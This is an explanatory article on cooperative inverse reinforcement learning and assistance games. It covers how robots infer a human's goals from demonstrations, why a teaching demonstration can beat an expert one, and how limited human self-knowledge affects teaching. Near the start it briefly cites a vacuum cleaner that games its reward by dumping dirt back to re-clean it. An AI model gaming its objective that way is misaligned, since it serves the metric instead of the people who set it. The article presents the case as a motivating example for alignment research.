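# When human demonstrations teach a machine poorly: value-learning games, limited self-knowledge and the designer's remedies

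## What is a value-learning game, and what is a demonstration for?

A value-learning game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what the goal is. The two players, called the human and the robot, receive the same reward, and the robot has to learn what earns it, mostly by watching the human. Researchers usually call such a model an assistance game, and its basic case is called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). "Robot" here means any AI system that learns a goal from a person, including a program that helps someone write code.

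The idea grew out of a problem with how designers instruct machines. They normally write a numerical objective for the machine to maximise, and that objective is often subtly wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which introduced CIRL, gives a textbook example of a vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Perhaps a machine could instead learn what people want from their behaviour.

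Suppose a woman shows her new household robot how she makes coffee. She grinds the beans, fills the machine, warms a mug under the tap, knocks a spoon off the counter, picks it up, pours the coffee and drinks it. Her behaviour is a demonstration because the robot can draw conclusions from it about what she values, but it isn't obvious which conclusions the robot should draw. She knocked the spoon off by accident, and the robot should not copy her by drinking the coffee. Warming the mug may matter to her a great deal, or it may be a habit she would drop without noticing.

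### Copying the behaviour or inferring the goal

A reward is a numerical score for what happens, and a reward function assigns a reward to each action in each situation. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. A belief is a probability distribution over something the robot cannot observe, such as 70% on "she wants the mug warm" and 30% on "she doesn't care".

The most direct way to use the coffee demonstration is behavioural cloning, which needs no rewards. The designer pairs each recorded situation with the action the expert took in it, and fits a policy that predicts the action from the situation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the method as conceptually simple because it turns imitation into ordinary supervised learning (fitting a model to labelled examples). The method also assumes that the expert acts optimally.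 A cloned policy cannot distinguish an accident, such as dropping the spoon, from a deliberate step, such as using the beans, except that the accident may happen less often.

It also transfers poorly to new conditions. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a skill can fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes. For example, a robot may recognise a new cup but be unable to grip it. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a small example in which a cloned policy, moved unchanged into a new environment, produces meaningless behaviour even from the same starting point. The problem matters more outside factories, where robots inevitably meet combinations of tasks and constraints that no one can list in advance, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Principles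 of Robot Autonomy*.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the goal instead. It starts from behaviour, assumes that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This is the reverse of planning, which starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. A robot that has inferred "she wants hot coffee soon after waking" can make a new plan in an unfamiliar kitchen with a different machine. Ng and Russell, in a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

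A large set of reward functions will fit any given behaviour, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits all behaviour perfectly, because then no action is better than any other. So IRL needs something besides the demonstration to choose among the candidates, such as a prior belief about which goals people tend to have.

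A robot that correctly infers the woman's reward function can still behave wrongly if it adopts that function as its own. Hadfield-Menell told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a robot that watches someone's morning routine and naively optimises what it inferred will wash its own face and try to drink coffee itself. The woman would like the robot to have her coffee ready while she washes her face. A simple fix is to set the robot's objective from the start as "earn reward for this human" and keep it fixed, so that learning about her only makes the robot better at meeting that objective.

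A second defect of plain IRL, harder to repair, is that it assumes the human acts as if no one were watching. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark, making coffee efficiently in front of a passive robot is an inefficient way to teach it to get coffee. She might do better to explain the steps and show it where she keeps the spare beans, while the robot asks about the button with the steam symbol. Plain IRL doesn't account for these exchanges, because it assumes that she only does the task while the robot watches.

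### The game

CIRL therefore puts both players into one model. The game starts with a randomly drawn state of the world and a randomly drawn reward parameter θ (theta), which determines what the human values. The human observes θ and the robot does not, but both know the prior probability of each value of θ. At each step, both players see the current state and choose an action. They both receive the same reward and see each other's actions, and the world moves to a new state.

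In symbols, the game is the tuple

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | where the mug is, whether the machine is on |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | the actions open to the human and to the robot | she can grind, pour or speak; it can fetch or ask |
| T(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | the probability of the next state, given the present state and both actions | pressing the button usually starts the machine |
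| Θ | the possible reward parameters θ | strong or weak, warm mug or any mug |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | the reward that both players receive | high when she has the coffee she likes |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | the prior probability of each starting state and θ | most people like their coffee hot |
| γ | the discount factor, from 0 to 1, which sets how much later reward counts | coffee now against coffee in an hour |

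A solution is a pair of policies, πᴴ for her and πᴿ for the robot. The best pair maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

Her policy may depend on θ. The robot's may not, and this is the only asymmetry of information in the game. (That she knows θ herself is an assumption, and a debatable one.)

The human's teaching and the robot's learning both follow from the shared reward, although the game's definition requires neither. If spending two minutes showing the robot the right grind will get the human better coffee for a year, those two minutes raise the total reward, so an optimal policy includes them.

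Because θ is the only thing the human knows that the robot doesn't, the robot can discard the details of what it has seen and keep only the current state and its belief about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies needs only this information. They also showed how to convert the game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker, with one hidden state for each combination of s and θ. A kitchen with 1,000 states and ten possible values of θ gives 10,000 hidden states.

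That is far easier than the general problem of two players with private information, but still hard. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that planning over beliefs remains too slow for a robot to do while it acts, and gives an exact solution for games in which a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty. When the players meet repeatedly, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms whose benchmark is a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best pair of policies in hindsight would have earned. No efficient algorithm can keep up with a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problem that most researchers believe to be distinct are the same.

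Partly for this reason, the industry took a different approach. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by a researcher who worked on these games as a student, reports that by 2022 the standard method was to train a reward model on human preferences and then train a neural network to maximize that model's reward, with no human acting alongside. Its author thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory.

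The first half of that verdict now looks less secure. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a Minecraft house-building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where earlier work had managed fewer than twenty. A simulated human building alone placed or broke blocks about 200 times and completed 71% of the house. With the assistant, the simulated human took 158 such actions and the pair completed 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant. As for the theory, Hadfield-Menell himself told Filan that assistance games are mainly an analytical tool. They can be used to quantify the value of a demonstration.

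### Learning first, acting later

One version of the game has two phases. In the learning phase, the human and the robot take turns, and the robot watches what she does. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human wants paperclips and staples. The number θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on paperclips, and 1 − θ is the weight she puts on staples. In the learning phase, she makes two items, in any mix. In the deployment phase, the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

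Suppose every θ is equally likely at first, and she makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one staple and one paperclip if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. The robot knows this rule and sees her make two staples, so it infers that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. It should then act as if θ were 1/6. At that value, 90 staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, the mixed batch is worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples.

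No more evidence is coming, so the robot gains nothing by keeping its options open. It can only judge each action by its average reward over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probability. Since the reward here is linear in θ, that average equals the action's reward at the average θ, so the robot can act as if the average θ were the true one.

Without the demonstration, the average would have been 1/2, and the robot would have made the mixed batch, which had an expected value of 50, against 45 for either pure batch. If she cared only about staples, she would have got 50 instead of a possible 90 and lost 40. This loss is called regret, the reward lost because the robot acts on the goal it inferred instead of the true one. The purpose of a demonstration in this game is to reduce regret, and her two staples, which hardly matter in themselves, reduced it to zero.

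A robot that acts on its average estimate of θ will make the mixed batch both when it is certain that θ is 1/2 and when it considers 0 and 1 equally likely. The mixed batch is the right choice in the first case, but in the second it loses 40 whether θ is 0 or 1.

A player's best response is the policy that gets the most reward given the other player's fixed policy. Suppose the human gives an expert demonstration, meaning that she takes whatever action gets the most reward in the task at hand and ignores what the robot will learn from it. The robot's best response is then to run IRL and act on the average θ. But in some games, expert demonstration is provably not the human's best response to such a robot.

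### Allowing for mistakes

People do not always pick the best action, and a robot that assumes they do will take every slip for a preference. The usual remedy is a model called noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward she can expect from taking action a now and acting well afterwards. The coefficient β measures how reliably she chooses the best action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she approaches perfect rationality.

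If filter coffee is worth 3 to her and instant is worth 2, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−β)) that she makes filter. That is 50% with β = 0, 73% with β = 1, and 95% with β = 3. The probability depends only on β and the gap between the two values. If filter were worth 5, three points more than instant, she would pick it 95% of the time even at β = 1. In this model, the more value a mistake would lose her, the less often she makes it.

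The robot applies Bayes' rule to this model to infer her preference from her choices. Suppose β is 1 and the robot starts out undecided between two hypotheses, that she prefers filter coffee by one point and that she prefers instant by one point. One morning of filter coffee raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 73%, and three in a row raise it to 95%. If she makes instant on one of the three mornings, the probability is only 73%. A robot that assumed she was perfectly rational could not explain this mix of choices, because neither hypothesis would allow her to switch.

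A whole demonstration fits the same formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats it as a single choice among all the courses of action she could have taken. The robot can learn more from this than from a comparison of two options, because she has chosen one course of action over every alternative. But nobody writes the alternatives down, so the robot may get them wrong. If there was no oat milk in the house, her use of cow's milk isn't evidence of which she prefers.

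*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several theoretical justifications for the formula, but notes that other models of noisy choice are plausible and that richer models are needed to infer people's values accurately. One danger is that the robot can dismiss anything it fails to understand as noise. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagines a coffee robot whose owner usually orders rich drinks but occasionally orders a light one to stay within a weekly calorie budget. The robot has no concept of the budget, so it treats the light orders as mistakes and soon makes her only rich drinks.

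### Two meanings of "suboptimal"

A demonstration can be suboptimal because it earns less reward than it could in the task, or because it teaches less than it could about θ. These two meanings are easy to confuse, but a demonstration can be suboptimal in one sense and not the other.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example from driving. In its traffic scenario, a perfectly rational driver merges and drives on in the same way whether or not she cares much about speed. Her driving earns the maximum reward but teaches the robot nothing about how much she cares about speed. Her actions are equally probable under both hypotheses, so the robot's belief doesn't change when it applies Bayes' rule.

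Suppose instead that the driver is short-sighted and weighs only the next few moments. If she cares little about speed, she merges and stays in her lane. If she cares a lot, she starts to pass on the right, which gains ground at once but is a poor move over the whole drive. She gets less reward than the rational driver, but a robot that knows she is short-sighted can infer her preference from her driving. If the two preferences were equally likely beforehand, her behaviour gives the robot the one bit of information it was missing, while the rational driver's behaviour gives it none. Chan and colleagues measure teaching this way, as the mutual information between behaviour and θ, which is the average amount by which seeing the behaviour reduces uncertainty about θ.

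The reward in the task depends on what the demonstrator does and on the world, but what she teaches also depends on the robot's human model, its assumption about how her values turn into behaviour. A robot that assumes she plans carefully will interpret the same swerve to the right differently from one that doesn't.

The two scales can also rank people differently over a whole collaboration. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a human who repeatedly picks among options of unknown value while a robot, which sees her picks but not her rewards, tries to help. A human who does worse than another on her own can do better with the robot if her choices give it more information about the rewards she has received.

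## Why can a skilled demonstration be a poor lesson?

In a value-learning game, the human also benefits from the reward the robot earns after her demonstration. She can therefore sometimes earn more in total by doing the task slightly worse than an expert would, if that gives the robot a better estimate of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this with the game about paperclips and staples.

### The theorem

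The result concerns the two-phase game. Let πᴱ be the policy of expert demonstration, and let br(π) be the best response to a policy π. Theorem 3 of the 2016 paper is that there are games of this kind in which

br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ

When the human demonstrates expertly, the robot's best response, br(πᴱ), is to run IRL and act on its average estimate of θ. In some games, the human would earn more reward with that robot by doing something other than expert demonstration. She then has a reason to break the assumption the robot learns from, even though both are trying to maximize the same reward.

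### Paperclips and staples in full

As before, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. She earns 2(1 − θ) for two staples, 1 for one of each, and 2θ for two paperclips. So an expert makes two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above 1/2. At 1/2 the three options tie, and in the proof she makes one of each.

A robot that expects an expert responds as follows.

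| She makes (paperclips, staples) | The robot infers | Average θ | The robot makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | θ is below 1/2 | 1/4 | (0, 90) |
| (1, 1) | θ is 1/2 | 1/2 | (50, 50) |
| (2, 0) | θ is above 1/2 | 3/4 | (90, 0) |

For example, when the average θ is 1/4, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and the mixed batch only 50.

If the human knows that the robot works this way, she can choose her two items to get a total of 92 staples, 51 of each item, or 92 paperclips. These totals are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ, respectively.

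Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, the expert choice, she gets 1.02 at once and 45.9 from the robot's 90 staples, a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, she gets 1 at once and 50 from the robot, a total of 51. That is 0.02 less in the demonstration but 4.1 more afterwards.

To find where she should switch, set the value of 92 staples equal to the value of the mixed total:

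92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

At the other boundary, 92θ = 51, so θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Her best response is to make one of each whenever θ lies between the two boundaries, whereas the expert does so only at a single value of θ.

The robot has no reason to change its behaviour in response. When the human makes one of each, the robot can now infer that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, but the average is still 1/2, so the mixed batch is still best. Two staples now imply an average θ of about 0.22, which makes 90 staples an even better choice than before. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify them as the best pair for this game. An expert almost never makes one of each, since θ has no chance of being exactly 1/2, so that action was available as a signal, and the robot already responded to it in a useful way.

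More information is not always better, though. Compare the human in the earlier example, who divided the range of θ into equal thirds. Averaging over all values of θ gives these results:

| Her policy | She makes one of each when θ is | Information about θ | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | exactly 1/2 | 1 bit | 69.00 |
| Best response | between 41/92 and 51/92 | 1.39 bits | 69.27 |
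| Equal thirds | between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1.58 bits | 68.11 |

A human who divides the range of θ into equal thirds, one for each choice she can make, teaches the robot the most about θ but earns the least. If θ is 0.35, she makes one of each and ends up with 51, when two staples would have led to 59.8. Her choice gives the robot accurate information about θ, but it leads the robot to make a less valuable batch.

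Research on optimal teaching aims instead to make learning efficient. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) look for the smallest set of demonstrations that identifies the demonstrator's reward function or an equivalent one. They treat this as a set cover problem (choosing the fewest sets that together include every item), which a fast algorithm can solve approximately. In a value-learning game, by contrast, information is useful only if it improves the robot's actions by enough to outweigh the reward lost in conveying it.

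The theorem is an existence result, so a single game is enough to prove it. It doesn't establish how common such games are or how much the human can gain in them by departing from expert behaviour. In the game shown in the table, she departs from it for about 11% of the possible values of θ. She never gains more than 5 by doing so, and on average the gain is 0.27, or 0.4% of the total. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless draw the general conclusion that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate for fast learning rather than for reward. This is a prediction about people, so checking it takes experiments such as those in *Showing versus Doing*.

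### What expert behaviour leaves out

The paperclip expert shows which item she prefers but not how strongly. An expert with θ below 1/2 makes two staples whether she has no use for paperclips or likes them almost as much as staples. The robot needs the strength of the preference to choose between 90 staples and the mixed batch.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calculates the most a robot can learn when experts with different goals take the same action, and calls this limit an inference ceiling. In its example, a human and a robot are building a structure from four blocks. Two are already stacked, and each player will add one more. Goal A is to put both remaining blocks at the side, while goal B is to put one at the side and one on top, in either order.

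An expert with goal A always puts her block at the side, while an expert with goal B does so half the time. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely under A. If the robot assigned A a probability of p before seeing a block at the side, it assigns A a probability of 2p/(1 + p) afterward.

Suppose p starts at 20%. Her block at the side raises it to 33%, so the robot still assigns B a higher probability, puts its own block on top and completes the wrong structure. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, completing the same wrong structure. Whenever p starts below 1/3, she cannot get structure A. Having the robot assume that she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already describes a perfect expert.

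Unlike the human in the paperclip example, this one can't solve her problem alone, because the robot also has to treat her choice of position as deliberate. If both players understand that "side" means A and "top" means B, one block is enough to identify her goal. Signalling B this way doesn't set her back, because under that goal the order of the blocks makes no difference. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that a single round of such reasoning yields the best possible pair of policies whenever each goal has its own signal and no signal sets the human back. In that round, the robot works out how a human would teach a slightly noisy robot that expects an expert, and interprets her action accordingly. Real people may not behave in a way that justifies this interpretation.

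Less skilled demonstrators can also supply information that an expert's demonstration leaves out. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) consider racing teams that can watch amateurs as well as professionals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best driver always takes action 1 rather than action 2. Then action 1 is at least as good, but the gap could be anything up to 1. If another driver takes action 2 and the team knows she loses at most 0.1 by it, the gap can't be more than 0.1. She is useful only because she acts differently from the best driver and is known to do nearly as well.

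In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) learn from imperfect demonstrators alone. They give each demonstrator a maximum loss and keep only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within her limit. They proved that a sufficiently varied group can narrow these down to reward functions that make the truly optimal behaviour optimal or nearly so, even if nobody in the group comes close to behaving that way. However, if a demonstrator loses more than her stated maximum, the robot may reject the true reward function along with the false ones.

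### How to compute a teaching demonstration

In the paperclip game the human can compare all her options, which is rarely practical in a larger task. So Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised an approximate rule for rewards that are a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as how close the robot is to a given spot, and θ contains one weight for each feature.

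If φ(s) is the list of features in state s, the reward there is φ(s)ᵀθ, the sum of the features weighted by θ. The feature counts φ(τ) are the totals of the features along a whole route τ. Two policies with the same expected feature counts earn the same reward, whatever θ is. A robot that expects an expert and acts on its average estimate of θ will therefore adopt a policy that reproduces the counts it saw in the demonstration, even if they are unrepresentative of what the demonstrator values.

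The rule for choosing a demonstration is

τᴴ = argmaxτ [ φ(τ)ᵀθ − η ‖φθ − φ(τ)‖² ]

The first term is the reward she earns during the demonstration. In the second, φθ stands for the average counts the robot would expect from someone whose true parameter is θ. The further her actual counts are from φθ, the more they suggest some other θ, and the larger the penalty. η sets the weight of the penalty. With η = 0, the rule gives an expert demonstration.

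Suppose a person has ten steps to divide between two places, A and B. Each step at A is worth 1, each step at B is worth 0.8, and travel takes no time. An expert spends all ten steps at A and earns 10. But suppose the robot allows for some noise in people's choices, so it expects someone with these values to spend six steps at A and four at B on average. With η = 0.05, the expert demonstration has a penalty of 0.05 × (4² + 4²) = 1.6 and scores 8.4. The best demonstration is seven steps at A and three at B, which earns 9.4 with a penalty of 0.1 and scores 9.3.

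The expert's ten steps at A would have taught the robot that A is good, but nothing about B. That does no harm if the robot always starts next to A, but if it starts next to B, it may walk across the whole map for a reward only slightly better than B's.

Ideally, the penalty would be the regret each demonstration causes. But to calculate regret, the demonstrator would have to work out what the robot would infer and then plan for every route she considers, so the rule uses the squared distance as a substitute that is easier to compute.

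### The grid experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated navigation task. In the first half of each run, a simulated human steered the robot around a grid, starting from the middle. In the second half, the robot started from a random cell and chose its own moves. Each feature was highest at one point on the map and faded with distance. Both players knew where these points were, but only the human knew the features' weights, which the experimenters drew at random between −1 and 1.

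The experimenters drew 500 sets of weights for maps with three features and for maps with ten. For each set, the simulated human gave one expert demonstration and one teaching demonstration. The robot learned from each demonstration using maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the human is noisily rational in choosing among whole routes.

The main measure was regret. The second was the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the routes that the inferred weights predict and those that the true weights predict. The third was the distance between the inferred rewards and the true ones. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages in his thesis, where lower is better on every measure:

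| Features | Demonstration | Regret | KL divergence | Distance between rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Teaching | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Teaching | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

Teaching demonstrations did better than expert ones on all three measures (p < 0.0001 for each). They cut regret by 98% with three features and by 73% with ten. In one example, the expert went straight to the best spot on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. The teaching demonstration visited both good areas.

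With ten features, teaching improved the robot's estimate of the rewards by only 13% but removed most of the regret. Presumably the remaining errors seldom changed which way the robot went. This fits the paperclip game, where the robot needs to know θ only well enough to choose the right batch.

These effects are much larger than the 0.4% in the paperclip game, but the comparison favours teaching in two ways. First, none of the three measures counts the reward that the human gives up during her demonstration, so the experiment shows that the robot learns better but not how much the pair gains overall. Second, there were no human subjects. An algorithm produced every teaching demonstration, and unlike a person with a joystick, it had the exact weights and was designed around the robot's way of learning.

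### Why the robot should expect some noise

Maximum-entropy IRL has a setting for how reliably the robot expects the human to choose well, which corresponds to β in the noisy-rationality formula. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied this setting in a follow-up experiment and found that regret after teaching demonstrations was lowest at intermediate values.

The two places A and B show why. If β is 0, the robot expects everyone to move at random, so no demonstration can change its estimate of what a person values. If β is very large, it expects anyone who prefers A at all to spend all ten steps there. It then expects the same behavior from a person who values B at 0.8 and one who values it at 0.1, so neither can show the robot which she is. With moderate noise, the robot might expect six steps at A from the first person and nine from the second, so each can show her preference by following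 the pattern expected of her.

In that experiment, only the robot's expectation changed. Chan and colleagues proved that noise in the human's actual choices can also help. They constructed problems with a single state and two actions in which a perfectly rational human reveals nothing about θ, while a noisily rational one reveals it completely, however many values θ can take. For example, someone who always chooses rationally makes filter coffee rather than instant every morning, whether she prefers it by one point or by three. A noisy chooser makes instant more often if her preference is one point than if it is three, so the frequency of her slips shows how much she cares. Estimating that frequency takes many mornings, because a single slip reveals very little.

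Noise is useful only where perfect choices would look the same for different values of θ. Hadfield-Menell also studied a human who repeatedly picks the best option from freshly drawn sets. In that setting, more reliable choices reveal θ faster, probably because the options keep changing, so people with slightly different values will eventually pick differently even if they never make a mistake.

### What the teacher has to know

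To give the best demonstration, the human has to know how the robot will interpret it. Hadfield-Menell uses a game to show what can go wrong. The human demonstrates a route where lava plays no part, and the robot must later choose between a region with lava and one without. Lava is equally likely to be good or bad for the human, who has at least two equally good routes to demonstrate.

If she takes the left route when lava is good and the right route when it's bad, and the robot knows this, it always picks the correct region and she loses no reward by teaching it. The opposite code would work equally well, but if she uses one code and the robot assumes the other, it always picks the wrong region. If the robot ignores her choice of route, she has no reason to choose carefully, so the robot has no reason to start paying attention. Each policy is a best response to the other, although a better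 pair exists. Theorem 3 avoids this difficulty by fixing the robot's inference rule in advance and assuming that the human knows it.

She also has to know θ. Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the human is assumed to know the payoff only in the basic version of an assistance game, and he lists extensions to people who are imperfectly rational or don't know their own preferences. In the paperclip game, small errors of self-knowledge near the switching points reduce the payoff only slightly. If θ is 0.44 and she thinks it is 0.45, she makes one of each and gets a payoff of 51 instead of 51.52.

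If her error about θ is larger, trying to teach can give a worse result than just doing the task. Suppose her true θ is 0.3 and she believes it is 0.49. If she tries to teach, she makes one paperclip and one staple and gets 51. If she just does the task as well as she can, she makes two staples, since both numbers are below 1/2, and gets 64.4.

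## How much must people know about their own reasons in order to teach?

In CIRL, the human observes θ. Mathematically, this means only that her policy may depend on θ, so someone who likes staples can act differently from someone who likes paperclips. In some games, a real person may also have to judge results, say how strongly she prefers one thing to another, or work out how the robot will interpret her. She may be able to do one of these without being able to do the others.

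### Four meanings of "the human observes θ"

In the weakest sense, a person observes θ if her actions depend on it. She reaches for the staples because she likes staples, whether or not she can explain why. An expert demonstration requires only this, which is a large part of its appeal. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that experts can demonstrate a task even if they don't know how to program a machine to do it.

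Recognising a good outcome takes a little more self-knowledge. The teacher has to pick which of two results she prefers, such as two batches of office supplies, though she needn't know what makes it better. A robot that learns from comparisons relies on this ability.

Written instructions require a person to report what she values and how much. A teaching demonstration doesn't require her to put θ into words, but she needs an equally accurate idea of it and must also predict what the robot will conclude from each action she might take. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that cognitive ability is probably among the biggest limits on how well people can deliberately communicate their goals. A designer can choose the robot's policy but not the human's, which depends on her biology, training and upbringing.

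The office-supplies game shows the difference. Suppose θ is 0.48, so she slightly prefers staples.

| What she can do | What this makes possible | What happens when θ is 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on θ | Expert demonstration | She makes two staples |
| Recognise good outcomes | Comparisons | Offered 90 staples or 50 of each item, she picks the mixed batch |
| Report what she values and how much | Written instructions | She writes that she likes staples only slightly better |
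| Predict what the robot will conclude | Teaching demonstration | She makes one of each, so the robot makes the mixed batch |

Now suppose she knows that she prefers staples but can't tell that θ is near one half. Her expert demonstration leads the robot to make 90 staples, which are worth 46.8 to her, while the mixed batch would have been worth 50. Writing "I prefer staples" doesn't help, because the robot has already inferred that from her two staples. She also won't think of making one of each, since as far as she knows, she wants a big batch of staples.

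She could still teach the robot by comparing the two batches. They are worth the same when 90(1 − θ) = 50, or θ = 4/9, so her choice shows whether θ is above or below 4/9, which is all the robot needs to choose between them. But she has to notice a difference of about 6% in value, and the robot has to come up with the right question to ask.

Recognising success can also make up for a missing explanation. *Learning from Ambiguous Demonstrations with Self-Explanation Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Zha, Guan and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a task in which a human steers a robot to push a ring into a blue region and a block into a yellow one. The two regions can swap colours between attempts. One flawless demonstration doesn't show whether the colours or the locations mattered, and the demonstrator doesn't explain. The robot learns which mattered by comparing its own successful and failed attempts.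 However, it needs a signal when it succeeds, and engineers have to give it a list of relations that might matter, such as "the ring is in the blue region".

### Reasons people give and causes they miss

Much of the doubt about people's self-knowledge goes back to a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which argued that people have little or no introspective access to the processes behind their choices, meaning little or no ability to observe and report them. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) calls the review seminal.

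In one of their studies, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked. These people lacked even the weakest kind of self-knowledge, because their choices didn't depend on the value of the stockings. A robot that took the choices as evidence of value would wrongly infer that the right-hand pair was better.

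Another study tested where people's explanations come from. Women read a long job application in which the experimenters had varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and then reported how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, who had never seen the application, guessed how such facts would influence them. The readers' reports and the outsiders' guesses agreed closely, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.)

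When the readers rated the applicant's intelligence, their reports of what had influenced them were accurate, with a correlation of 0.94 with the facts' true effects, but the outsiders' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, as anyone else could, rather than by looking inward. Such explanations are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

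These studies are a limited guide to self-knowledge in general, because Nisbett and Wilson picked many of the situations expecting people to be wrong about them. They also accepted that their results didn't rule out accurate reports of such processes, for instance from people told in advance to pay attention.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

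Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. They later repeated the trick with tastes and smells, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

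The participants explained choices they hadn't made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as choices they had made. Some cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had originally picked, so some trace of the real choice survived. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swap but were too polite or embarrassed to mention it.

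The swap happened after the choice, so it doesn't cast doubt on the choice. A robot would do better to learn from a person's choice of face than from what she said about it later. It should also be careful about treating silence as approval. If a robot serves instant coffee to someone who ordered filter and she drinks it without complaint, she may not have noticed.

### What experts leave out

People who have practised a task for years often leave out much of what they do when they explain it. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, studied three surgeons who were teaching colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a camera. They compared the surgeons' explanations with a fuller list of steps and decisions from cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews that draw out what experts know. The surgeons described only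 26% to 50% of the steps and 25% to 43% of the decisions they had to make.

A study by Yeung, McMillan and colleagues found smaller gaps for basic surgical skills. Each skill had between 12 and 29 steps, and surgeons omitted an average of 27% to 40% of them, depending on the skill. Only 30% to 48% of the steps were mentioned by all three surgeons. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* gives a higher figure for critical decisions, stating that medical experts typically fail to describe about 70% of them to novices. It attributes the omissions to mostly unconscious knowledge gained from experience.

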